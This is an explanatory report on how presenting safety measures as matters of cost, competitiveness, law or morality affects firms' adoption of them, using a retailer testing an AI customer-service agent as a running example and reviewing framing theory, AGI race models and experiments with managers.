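# How framing safety measures as cost or competitiveness considerations affects firms' adoption of them

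## What it means to present a safety measure as a matter of cost or competition

A safety measure is anything a firm does to make harm from its products or operations less likely or less severe, such as putting a guard on a machine, using a checklist in an operating theatre or testing software before release. Someone usually has to argue for the measure, and can cite the harm it prevents, the money it saves, the customers it attracts, the law that requires it or a moral duty to adopt it. Whether the choice of argument changes what firms do is an empirical question. It matters for companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) because many of the safety measures available to them are voluntary.

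Suppose a retailer plans to let an AI agent answer customers' questions and process refunds, and an employee wants to test the agent before release. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for software built on large language models, sets out the steps: decide which risks matter, set a pass mark for each, run the tests, and compare the results with the pass marks. The risks include invented answers, leaked data and users who persuade the system to break its own rules. Testers did something similar for the chatbot that serves travellers at Singapore's Changi Airport. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), they gave it simulated questions meant to resemble those of real customers and used an automated attacker to map how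 it responds under pressure.

The employee can put this test to her manager in five ways:

- As harm prevented: "It might tell someone with a faulty kettle that she can't have her money back, or show her another customer's address. Testing will catch a lot of that."
- As money saved: "Mistakes are cheaper to fix now than after release, when we'll be paying people to answer complaints and undo bad refunds."
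- As customers won: "Shoppers don't trust these bots. If ours gets things right and our rivals' don't, they'll come to us."
- As law obeyed: "We're liable for what it tells people. If it misleads them and we never checked, the regulator will come after us."
- As duty done: "People rely on what we tell them. We owe it to them to check, whether or not it pays."

The appeal to the woman with the kettle is a risk argument. Savings and new customers both belong to the business case, the argument that a measure benefits the firm financially. A measure can bring one without the other, as when a test saves money but no customer notices it. The appeal to liability is a compliance argument, which covers both current and expected law. The appeal to what the firm owes people is a moral argument.

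### Framing, information and incentives

All five pitches are for the same test, with the same price and the same faults to find. Framing means changing the reason given for a measure while its costs and effects stay the same.

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes a frame in communication, which is what the speaker stresses, from a frame in thought, which is what the listener considers relevant. A framing effect occurs when the speaker's emphasis changes the listener's, so an engineer who stresses savings may have no framing effect on a manager who was already thinking about them. People also bring their own frames to a discussion. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of practitioners who work with AI agents, found that many of them approached its questions through legal standards, company policy or business practice.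 The study sorted their reasoning into customer-centred, design-centred and ethics-centred patterns.

Druckman also distinguished equivalency framing, which restates the same fact, from emphasis framing, which draws attention to different considerations, each of which may be relevant. In the best-known experiment on equivalency framing, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. When the certain outcome was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it. When it was described as 400 people dying, 78% chose the gamble, although the outcomes were the same. Someone whose choice changes with the wording in this way looks inconsistent. The five pitches to the manager are emphasis framing, so a manager who is unmoved by harm but approves the test after hearing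 about customers may be consistent, because the speaker has reminded her of something she cares about.

How does emphasis change a decision? McLeod, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm*, a review of framing experiments, conclude that a message influences the weights people attach to considerations when they form a judgment. That suggests a rough way to keep framing apart from two other things that messages and policies do. Say the manager approves the test when

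w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ > c

Here each b is a benefit she expects, such as avoiding harm or saving money, each w is how much that benefit matters to her, and c is the cost she expects. Shop owners don't calculate this explicitly, but the formula helps distinguish framing from information and incentives. Framing changes the weights (the w's). Information changes the benefits and cost she expects (the b's and c), as a log of refund errors made by another retailer's agent would. Incentives change the actual benefits and costs, as when a legislature introduces a fine for misleading customers, an insurer cuts premiums for tested systems, or a large client requires testing in its contract.

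Giving a firm information is easiest to confuse with changing its incentives when the argument involves the law. A legislature that creates a fine changes a retailer's incentives, while a consultant who tells the retailer about a long-standing fine changes only what it knows. A compliance argument can also fail because the law changes. Colorado enacted an AI law in 2024 that required reasonable care and annual impact assessments. According to *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the state replaced that law before it took effect and dropped both requirements. Anyone who had used the 2024 law to argue for safety work lost that argument when the governor signed the new law in May 2026. The new law would not help the retailer's employee much either, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes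 routine "customer service triage" from the decisions it regulates.

Most real messages mix all of these elements. In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that agents can make firms more productive, and that customers who distrust an AI service are less likely to use it. It also says that a firm is responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even when someone else built the agent, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. It mentions "doing right by" customers as well. The advice to test agents before deployment appears among these points. Some of the guidance is emphasis, while the size of the fine will be new information to some managers and a reminder to others. A firm that receives the guidance directly from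 the regulator might also infer that enforcement is becoming more likely, even if the guidance doesn't say so. If researchers sent it to half the retailers in a country and that half tested more, they would know that the guidance worked but have little idea which part of it led to the extra testing.

Messages that differ only in their frame would isolate its effect, but McLeod and colleagues point out that different frames naturally bring different facts with them. McLeod and a co-author had earlier called removing those facts "defanging the frame". Few people would make a cost argument to a manager without estimating the cost. Experiments that leave out such facts may therefore understate the effect a cost frame can have in practice, while more realistic ones risk attributing the effect of the facts to the frame.

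### Who makes the argument, and to whom

Inside companies, safety staff frame measures for executives, a practice management scholars study as issue selling. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people at 13 companies about what had moved their employers to put more into responsible AI, the industry's umbrella term for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI systems. One interviewee, facing a team that wanted as much data as possible, argued that a more explainable system would get users to talk more and so yield more data. Another, trying to set up an internal review, presented it as quick and easy compared with what a university would demand. This was almost purely a cost frame, but the interviewee's team had also pared the process down, so the review really did take less work.

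Regulators such as the CMA present safety measures to firms as a matter of cost or competition, and campaigners do the same for whole industries. In *Responsible AI as a Business Necessity*, Ganapini and Butalid (2025) urge advocates to stop presenting AI ethics solely as a moral imperative and to recast it as "a strategic business advantage". Much of their case rests on regulation and public pressure, so they too are discussing firms' incentives as well as how AI ethics is presented.

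Finally, firms frame safety measures for their customers and investors. IMDA observes that AI companies generally test to demonstrate compliance, and that more of them now see testing as a way to build users' trust. Public claims about testing are poor evidence of motive, because a retailer that tested its agent only because its lawyers told it to can still advertise the test as care for its customers. Such claims can also be poor evidence of effort. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that companies were competing to demonstrate responsibility while nobody agreed on how much was enough.

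It also matters whether a firm develops AI systems or deploys them in its business. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines these roles more precisely. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its authority for anything beyond personal activity. A retailer that rents a finished agent is a deployer, but one that commissions an agent and runs it under its own brand could also be a provider. Colorado's new act also separates their duties. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers documentation of a system's known limitations, and deployers must give notice to consumers.

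The same pitch means different things to the developer and the retailer. A developer may have to accept a slower release or a weaker product in exchange for safety, a sacrifice known as the safety tax. For the retailer, the test is a modest project that might prevent complaints its own staff would otherwise receive. A deployer can also make testing a condition of purchase, which gives the developer an incentive to test where before it had only its safety team's argument. Evidence from hospitals and factories mostly concerns organisations that adopt a measure someone else devised, so it is a better guide to deployers than to the few companies building the most advanced models.

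### The steps of adoption

Adoption means putting a measure into use, but several earlier steps can look like adoption. For the retailer's test, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. Interest: the manager opens the email about testing, or asks a question.
2. Intention: she says the retailer will test the agent.
3. Request: she asks a testing firm for a quote, or a regulator for its guidance.
4. Purchase: the retailer pays for the test or sets aside staff time.
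5. Full implementation: the testers cover what customers really ask, the engineers fix what the testers find, and the agent stays offline until it passes.
6. Survival of a budget cut: sales fall, the finance department looks for savings, and the testing continues.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It finds that awareness of responsible AI has grown, but that recognising its value does not always make it a priority in daily work. It also describes decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a practice in name while the work goes on much as before. In finance, human resources and healthcare, organisations often wrote fairness testing into their formal requirements but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Some of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed described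 budget cuts in the form of hiring pauses, which left staff with more to do and let responsible AI work slip.

Each step requires more of a firm than the last, so an argument can succeed at one and fail at the next. Managers might open an email about savings more often but buy no more tests. The argument that persuades a firm to buy may also affect what it does afterwards, although this is harder to establish. A manager who bought testing to save money has a reason to drop it when the savings look doubtful, and some theorists expect a prominent financial reason to weaken the moral one, an effect they call crowding out. A manager who bought it for compliance may be satisfied with the paperwork alone. Studies that measure only clicks or stated intentions can't show whether firms buy the tests or what they do afterwards.

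### What each kind of study can show

| Kind of study | Cause | Real behaviour | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in which managers read different messages | Strong, because chance decides who reads what | Weak, since most record opinions or intentions | Possible, though most deal with other subjects |
| Field trials with real businesses | Strong for the message as a whole, weaker for the frame alone | Strong for clicks, requests and purchases, weaker for years of use | Mostly by analogy |
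| Records of which firms adopted a measure | Weak, because adopters differ from other firms in many ways | Strong, sometimes over many years | Mostly by analogy |
| Interviews and surveys inside companies | Weak, because people report what they believe worked | Second-hand | Direct |
| Companies' public documents | Very weak, because stated reasons may not be the operative ones | Announcements more than practice | Direct, chiefly for developers |

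Another weakness of experiments, which random assignment does not fix, is that participants read what the researcher gives them. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, ran a framing experiment over time on health care policy and let people choose their own information, and the results differed dramatically from earlier findings. Managers also choose what to read, so an argument that persuades everyone who reads it will have little effect if its subject line keeps most managers from opening it.

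The evidence on AI itself relies heavily on what practitioners say. Of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn which arguments people use and what obstacles they meet, but a much worse way to learn whether another argument would have worked as well. Wang and colleagues set out to learn from past successes, which makes sense for a toolkit but probably leaves out many cases where the same pitch failed.

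Research on whether safety measures pay for themselves can show that a business case is true without showing that hearing it changes what a manager does. A false business case might influence managers just as much, at least until someone checks it against the firm's accounts.

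## Theories of why the argument should matter to a firm

A firm that knew every cost and benefit of a safety measure, and weighed them consistently, would make the same decision whichever reason it was given. Economists often model firms this way. Psychologists and management scholars who think the reason matters have to explain how real firms depart from that model. Some of their explanations imply that the retailer's employee should talk to her manager about money, while others imply that doing so could lead the manager to refuse the test.

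### Losses, threats and opportunities

According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people judge an outcome by how far it departs from a reference point, usually their current situation, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Kahneman and Tversky estimated in 1992 that a typical participant weighted a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size. "Testing will save us 250,000" and "without testing we'll lose 250,000" describe the same money, so on this theory an employee arguing for testing should use the second sentence.

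Yet the theory also gives her a reason to avoid talking about losses. People who face losses tend to gamble, as most participants in the disease experiment did when they heard how many patients would die. A safety measure is like insurance: the firm accepts a sure cost to avoid a larger, uncertain one. Suppose the manager sees a choice between paying 400,000 for the test and running a one-in-three risk of losing 1,200,000. The average loss is the same, but on the 1992 estimates the gamble feels about 8% less bad than the payment, so the manager skips the test. If the risk is instead a 1% chance of losing 40 million, the average loss is still 400,000, but the gamble feels more than twice as bad as paying, because people who read about a small probability tend to give it too much weight. A loss frame should therefore work better for measures against rare disasters than for measures against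 everyday errors. Even that may not hold for a manager who judges the odds from experience, because Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learn probabilities that way tend to neglect rare events.

In 1987 Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson argued that executives sort ambiguous developments into categories and then respond partly to the category. Executives see a threat when a development looks negative, a loss seems likely and they feel they have little control, and an opportunity when it looks positive, a gain seems likely and they feel in control. They then notice and remember facts that fit the category. Dutton and Jackson expected threats to prompt large changes inside the firm, and opportunities to prompt smaller steps aimed at customers or markets. Testing an AI agent is an internal change, so warning a firm that its agent could land it in court seems a better way to promote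 testing than saying that shoppers will choose an agent they trust. The second argument might instead lead the firm to take a smaller step aimed at customers, such as adding a badge to its website.

According to *Strategic Issues*, a systematic review, researchers have used this scheme more than any other to categorise the issues executives face. Its wide use does not confirm its predictions, however. In *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*, Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner examined the prediction that an issue's label affects how much top executives take part in resolving it, and noted that it had lacked empirical support. Researchers have since tested the labels in hospitals, among other places.

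In 1981 Dutton, Barry Staw and Lance Sandelands had argued that threatened organisations become rigid, with leaders taking in less information, centralising control and falling back on what they already know how to do. This theory suggests that a frightened manager will retreat into routine, whereas prospect theory suggests that she will gamble. A factory with an established safety programme might respond to a threat by following the programme more strictly. A retailer that has never tested an AI agent has no such routine, and its habitual response to bad news may be to cut spending.

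### Getting onto the agenda

These theories assume that managers are already paying attention to the argument. In 1993 Dutton and Susan Ashford argued that top managers can attend to only a few issues, and that middle managers compete to sell them particular ones. A middle manager chooses how to present an issue, whom to involve, and whether to raise it formally or in private. She also risks her reputation, since executives remember who wasted their time. According to this theory, an issue should get more attention when it is described in language the leaders already use. A cost argument should therefore find a place on the agenda more easily in a firm that reviews costs every week.

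*Moves that matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001) examined 82 accounts of issue selling to learn what managers thought worked. The accounts came from 42 mid-level managers at a non-profit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. The managers thought packaging mattered, but so did involving other people and choosing the right moment. An employee who wins approval for her test with a cost argument the week after a rival's chatbot fails publicly may therefore credit the argument for a success that was due to timing. Issue selling also concerns the earliest stage of change, so the theory is much less useful for predicting whether engineers will fix the problems testers find.

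### How a business reason can displace a moral one

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick argued in 1999 that people decide what kind of decision they are facing before they decide what to do. They consider what is right if they see the decision as ethical, but work out what pays if they see it as a business decision. The theory implies that a small fine can make compliance worse than no fine, because managers infer from it that the decision is about cost and then find that the cost is low. A large fine restores compliance because complying is then cheaper. An employee who warns her manager about a trivial penalty could therefore do more damage than one who never mentions the law, but the CMA's figure of 10% of worldwide turnover should be large enough to persuade even a manager who considers only cost.

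Tenbrunsel, quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), uses the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986, to illustrate how seeing a decision as a business matter can affect ethical behavior. Engineers recommended the night before that the launch be postponed, but once it had become a "management decision", the contractor's managers went ahead. In her research, more than 94% of people who saw a decision through an ethical frame behaved ethically, compared with about 44% of those who saw it through a business frame. If those people arrived at their frames on their own, though, the gap might mean only that scrupulous people are quicker to see an ethical question.

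In *It's Just Business*, Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021) varied whether people saw a decision in a business or an ethical frame, and found that the frame affected how far they misrepresented the facts. In a pretest with 100 online participants, those in the business frame wrote more about costs and benefits, while those in the ethical frame wrote more about other people and thought more abstractly. When the researchers altered these thought processes directly, they could increase or reduce the misrepresentation. This suggests that an employee could argue for a safety measure on cost while still drawing attention to the people it protects. But the studies measured a form of dishonesty, and they don't directly show that a manager who hears about savings will care less about harms such as leaked addresses.

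The economic idea of crowding out raises a similar worry for a different reason. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, among others, have argued that people do good partly to show themselves and others what sort of people they are. If they are paid for a good deed, it no longer shows much about them. In 2012, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes distinguished between categorical crowding out, where the mere presence of a payment weakens the moral motive, and marginal crowding out, where the damage grows with the size of the payment. If the damage is categorical, the employee loses the manager's goodwill as soon as she mentions money, so she might as well mention every saving. If it is marginal, she loses more goodwill with each saving she lists. Both versions began as theories about real payments, so experimenters have had to test whether words alone can have the same effect.

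These theories also describe one person's motives, but a firm contains many people. A manager may come to see testing as a budget item while some of their engineers do not. *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping* similarly criticises research on punishment inside organisations because most studies follow a single party, although wrongdoing often involves actors, recipients and observers who respond to one another.

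In 2014, Tobias Hahn and three colleagues described two frames that managers use to think about social and environmental issues in general. Managers with a business-case frame look for ways to do good that also make money. Those with a paradoxical frame accept that the two aims can conflict and try to consider both. Hahn and colleagues expected business-case thinkers to notice fewer problems, but to know those problems well and act on them with practical, familiar solutions. They expected paradoxical thinkers to notice more problems, including some that nobody can solve at a profit, but to act cautiously because they feel torn. A paradoxical thinker at the retailer might realise that leaked addresses matter even though no customer will pay extra to prevent them, but still not have decided what to do when the agent goes live.

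These theories conflict on whether an employee should argue that a safety measure "will save us money." On Dutton and Ashford's account, the argument gets managers to listen to her. On Tenbrunsel and Messick's, it may lead them to think about budgets instead of customers. Both could be right if the argument helps win initial interest but does harm later, when the firm decides how thoroughly to test and whether to continue.

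### A decision rule

To see when the damage would matter, it helps to narrow the earlier formula to a single weight, the one a firm puts on harm to other people. The firm then adopts a measure if

G + sH + w(1 − s)H > C

Here G is the firm's private gain, such as money saved or customers won, and C is the measure's cost. H is the total harm, in money, that the measure prevents, and s is the share of that harm the firm itself would have borne through refunds, lawsuits or lost business. The rest falls on other people, and w is the weight the firm gives to it, ranging from zero if the firm ignores harm to others to one if it counts that harm like its own losses.

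In an invented example, the retailer's test costs 400,000 and saves it 250,000. The test also prevents harm worth 1,200,000, of which 120,000 would have fallen on the retailer and 1,080,000 on its customers. With w at zero, the retailer counts only its own benefits of 370,000 and declines, although the test is worth 1,450,000 to the retailer and its customers together. With w at 0.1, the customers' share adds 108,000, which brings the total to 478,000, and the retailer adopts. The retailer needs to give its customers' losses only a small weight to adopt the test, since any w above about 0.028 is enough.

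| Savings | w | Total benefit | Decision at a cost of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0 | 370,000 | Decline |
| 250,000 | 0.02 | 391,600 | Decline |
| 250,000 | 0.1 | 478,000 | Adopt |
| 350,000 | 0 | 470,000 | Adopt |
| 350,000 | 0.1 | 578,000 | Adopt |

A business argument helps most with a manager who cares little about outsiders and has overlooked some of the savings. Say the true savings are 350,000, but she thinks they are 250,000 because she has forgotten the staff time spent undoing bad refunds. If w is zero, she will refuse the measure, but approve it once someone points out the missing 100,000. Pointing it out counts as framing only if she already had the figure in her files; otherwise it is new information.

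The same argument makes no difference to a manager who has already counted the savings and whose concern for customers does not change. It also makes no difference when the manager would make the same decision without it. With savings of 350,000, the test pays for itself at any w, and if it cost 700,000, neither the savings nor a w of 0.1 would justify it.

The business argument works against adoption when it lowers w and raises expected savings too little to compensate. Suppose the manager expects savings of 250,000 and w is 0.1, so she is about to approve the measure. To secure her approval, the employee gives a presentation about efficiency that contains nothing new. If Tenbrunsel and Messick are right and w falls to 0.02, the total drops to 391,600 and she declines. To offset this fall in w, the presentation would have had to raise her expected savings by 86,400, which is the fall in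 w multiplied by the harm to others. If the measure protected outsiders from a thousand times as much harm, the same fall in w would lower the total by 86.4 million, and few business cases could add that much. So if business arguments do lower w, they are riskiest for measures that overwhelmingly benefit people outside the firm, such as precautions against catastrophic AI accidents.

Damage can also appear after the firm has bought the test. If the figures are annual, the retailer might adopt the test with w at zero and expected savings of 350,000, then find a year later that the savings are only 250,000. The total would then be 370,000 and the retailer would drop the test, while a firm with w at 0.1 would have kept it.

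The rule assumes that a firm buys the whole test or none of it, but real firms can buy half. Suppose each half costs 200,000. One looks for bad refunds and produces all the savings. The other looks for leaked addresses and other harms to customers, and prevents all the harm. With w at zero, the retailer buys the refund half and skips the privacy half, which is worth only 120,000 to it. It does the same when savings are 350,000 and the full test pays for itself, because it clears 150,000 on the refund half alone and only 70,000 on the whole test. With w at 0.1, the privacy half is worth 228,000, so the retailer buys both. Buying only the refund half is roughly what Hahn and colleagues would expect from business-case thinking, which leads firms to act promptly on the part of the problem that pays. So a sound business case for a package of measures doesn't guarantee that a firm will carry out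 all of them.

Real managers don't always make this kind of trade-off. Some would refuse to expose customers' addresses no matter how much money was at stake, and no value of w describes them well.

### When the measure slows the firm down

The rule also ignores rivals, which is reasonable for a retailer with a modest testing project. It is less reasonable for a company racing to build the most capable AI model, which may finish second if it is careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that ordinary models of research and development treat safety testing as a fixed cost or a temporary delay. In a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks, the fear of coming second leads developers to undervalue waiting.

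*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms that believe reaching AGI first is enormously valuable. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of coming first, while safety delays its arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that would hit every firm regardless of which one caused it.

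Their main result is that when more firms divide up the same total resources, each devotes a larger share to speed and a smaller share to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. A much simpler calculation illustrates the pressure to race. It assumes that all firms start level and that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm that slows down by 10% on its own then loses about 5% of its chance of winning if it has one rival, 7% if it has two and 9% if it has nine. With three firms and a prize of 30 billion, that is an expected loss of about 690 million, which counts as a cost in the decision rule. If all three slow down by 10%, their chances stay the same and there is no expected loss.

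The model also has a critical market size, below which firms can expect to gain from AGI on balance. In larger markets, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but below the critical size, when there are few firms, they can also make it safer because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety.

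If an employee of such a company wants three more months of testing before a release, arguing from competitiveness draws the executives' attention to their strongest reason for refusing. Customers do sometimes prefer safe products, but the extra customers would have to be worth more to the company than the lost chance of coming first. Better wording wouldn't sway the firms in the model either, because they already know the value of the prize and the size of the danger. They respond to changes in incentives, which in the model can come from fewer competitors, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public project. The employee would have a good competitive argument for the delay if rivals had to do the same testing, because the company wouldn't lose ground. Bueno de Mesquita interprets some companies' calls for regulation this way, since common rules ease the pressure to sacrifice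 safety in order to keep up.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think one company might be able to start a slowdown alone, because rivals should respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down themselves. In the model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), rivals slow only part of the way, so a lone company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Gan gives illustrative numbers for a period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through it in 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes into research lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, cuts the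 chance only to 53.6%. These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest that an argument that persuades a firm to increase its safety budget without delaying release may achieve fairly little. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but each of them still gains as much as before from speeding up.

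*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that rivals also affect whether a firm will stop development when the danger is high. A firm that sees little risk relative to the profits from further development will continue whatever its rival does. Once the risk is large enough, it would rather stop, but only if the rival stops too. The paper opens with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused, and answered "I think so." An executive who gives that answer has already accepted the risk argument and needs evidence about what rivals will do. In the model, if firms are not confident enough that their rivals are rational, they race until disaster strikes.

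Moral weight still matters when firms are racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 model in which two firms choose their speed at every moment, finds that firms that take any social losses into account (w above zero in the decision rule) can sustain a slower pace more easily. A competitive pitch that lowers w would then hurt a safety measure that slows the firm down in two ways, by reminding executives of the race and by weakening one of their few reasons for holding back.

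The claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous is open to dispute. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them once it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. Rivalry creates danger in both models, but they differ on the effect of additional rivals, so the effect of a crowded market depends on how the race works.

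Competition can also favour safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better tools for making models behave as intended. That is plausible for measures that improve the product, such as a test that stops an agent from inventing refund rules, and an appeal to competitiveness suits those measures. It is less plausible for a delay that customers never see, though even a delay can sometimes have a business case. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of going first can push firms to deploy too early, but also that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. The retailer's employee could tell her manager to let a competitor's agent make the expensive mistakes first. That might well win her a few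 more months, but it wouldn't protect the competitor's customers.

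## Experiments on business and moral arguments with managers

The experiments comparing business arguments with moral ones concern sustainability and social issues, such as green technology, diversity and poverty. None of those described here involved asking a manager to approve a safety measure. Safety measures are similar in that the firm pays and much of the benefit goes to people outside it. If talk of money leads a manager to care less about a polluted river, it could plausibly lead her to care less about a customer's leaked address. But a safety failure often leaves an identifiable victim who can sue, whereas the harm from carbon emissions is spread across everyone. The researchers also said little about the law, and they usually compared the business case with an appeal to responsibility or values rather than with a statement that a measure prevents harm.

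### Investments that don't pay

Rode, Heinz and colleagues (2021), in *How to encourage business professionals to adopt sustainable practices?*, ran an online experiment with 210 working people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays study participants. The participants came from 19 countries, with 71% from the United Kingdom, according to *Encouraging Sustainability*, the researchers' own account of the work in INSEAD Knowledge. Slightly more than half were managers with authority over staff, budgets or purchasing.

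The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group got videos and arguments saying that sustainability is good for business, another got videos and arguments about companies' responsibility to society and nature, and a control group got no arguments. The researchers also had participants write down two examples of where and why their own organisation had a responsibility to improve its environmental performance. Everyone then answered questions about how hard it is to engage businesses in sustainability, and about their own motivation and intention to promote it at work. They also said how inclined they were to approve several investments by an imaginary company. The investments differed in cost, benefit to the company's reputation and benefit to the environment.

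People who had heard the business case were no more motivated to act than the others and no more likely to say they would. They were no keener than people who had heard the responsibility argument, even on investments that promised financial and reputational gains. Their approval fell much further than the other two groups' when an investment lost money and did nothing for the company's reputation. The researchers suggest that the financial reason had crowded out people's own wish to protect the environment.

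Approval was lower in the business-case group than in the control group, which heard no argument, so the business case seems to have lowered approval somewhat. A gap with the responsibility group alone might have meant only that the responsibility videos raised approval while the business videos had no effect. However, the paper's abstract mentions only the gap with the responsibility group, so that is probably the firmer result.

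For the retailer, the closest equivalent is the half of the test that looks for leaked addresses. An employee who opens by talking about savings might lose that half.

The study found no effect on motivation, but it could have missed a small increase from the business case. Three equal groups would have had 70 people each. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which would be a large effect for a few videos. The chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is only about one in five.

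Rode and colleagues also told everyone what each investment would cost and bring, so the business case could not help by revealing overlooked savings. The videos could change how much people cared about money but not what they knew about the investment, so the experiment is a better test of framing than of new information.

The responsibility group rated engaging businesses in sustainability as harder than the other two groups did. Rode and colleagues conclude that professionals believe the business case works better, although it hadn't worked better on the professionals in this experiment. They recommend using both arguments together and being open about any conflict between profit and sustainability. That may be good advice, but no group in the experiment was given both arguments.

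### What employees remember saying

Employees also seem to believe that managers want to hear about money. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007), Scott Sonenshein found that people who raise social issues at work tend to emphasize economic arguments and downplay moral ones, especially when talking to someone of higher status or with little interest in corporate social responsibility (CSR), a company's voluntary social and environmental work.

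In *The money or the morals?* (2019), Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, including Sonenshein, argue that these employees are making a mistake. The paper's three surveys about real episodes and one experiment gave conflicting results.

In one survey, the researchers asked 141 working adults about times when they had spoken to management about a social issue. The issues included local charities, disaster relief, and race and gender at work, according to Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause*. Participants reported how far they had argued that acting was morally right, and how far they had argued that it suited the organisation's values. Moral language worked best when participants had also appealed to the organisation's values.

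The next survey also asked managers, rather than relying only on employees to judge their own success. The researchers used a company that works with hundreds of business organisations to find 88 pairs, each made up of an employee and the manager he or she had tried to persuade. Employees reported what they had argued, while managers rated how persuasive the employees had been and reported whether the organisation had acted. Moral language was again associated with success when employees tied it to the company's mission. Economic language and moral language without that link were less successful. Mayer, quoted in the American Psychological Association's *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019), said that moral language on its own "might backfire" because it draws attention to how little the issue has to do with the organisation's main work.

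A larger survey of 305 pairs examined why this might happen. Managers reported how much time and money they had given the issue and whether they would have felt guilty about refusing. The results supported anticipated guilt as the explanation, but did not support the idea that moral language inspires managers to do good. A company's own values could produce this guilt. For example, a manager at a retailer that advertises how well it looks after its customers would find it awkward to tell an employee that checking for leaked addresses isn't worth the money.

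In all three surveys, employees chose what to say and to whom, a problem that Sonenshein's earlier finding makes worse. If employees save their moral arguments for managers who already care, those arguments will appear to succeed even if the wording makes no difference. An employee with an unsympathetic manager would talk about costs and get turned down, and the refusal would be counted as a failure of economic language. The surveys that questioned managers as well as employees avoid relying on one person's account, but they don't fix this problem.

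"Fit" is also hard to separate from the issue itself. Rice Business gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which managers at a water utility will join more readily than managers at a paper mill or an IT company. Wording can't change what a firm does, so some of what the surveys attribute to language may come from employees who picked a cause that already mattered to their firm. Safety staff may find fit easier to achieve than most employees, since few companies would say that avoiding harm to customers is irrelevant to their mission.

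The experiment avoided these problems by controlling what people read. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company and that an employee had suggested a green technology. The participants read business and moral arguments for it and rated how persuasive the employee was. The economic framing did better than the moral one. According to the paper's abstract, the four studies together support the view that moral language has the most influence, but Mayer's description of this experiment doesn't support that view.

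Mayer's explanation is that people who imagine being a supervisor think of the bottom line because they believe supervisors should. This is plausible but incomplete, because Rode's participants also made decisions for an imaginary company, and the business case did not persuade them. A better explanation may be that the two experiments measured different things. Mayer's participants judged whether the employee was persuasive, while Rode's said what they themselves would approve. People may regard a business argument as the professional way to make a request and still be no more willing to spend the money. This would also explain why Rode's professionals expected the business case to work better than it did.

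Mayer's talk *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?* (2016), given three years before the paper, summarised five studies of employees promoting social issues at work. The business case had no effect, and the moral case sometimes had a positive one. All the average ratings on his chart were between 5 and 6, so even the best combination of moral language and fit raised an employee's rated effectiveness by less than a point.

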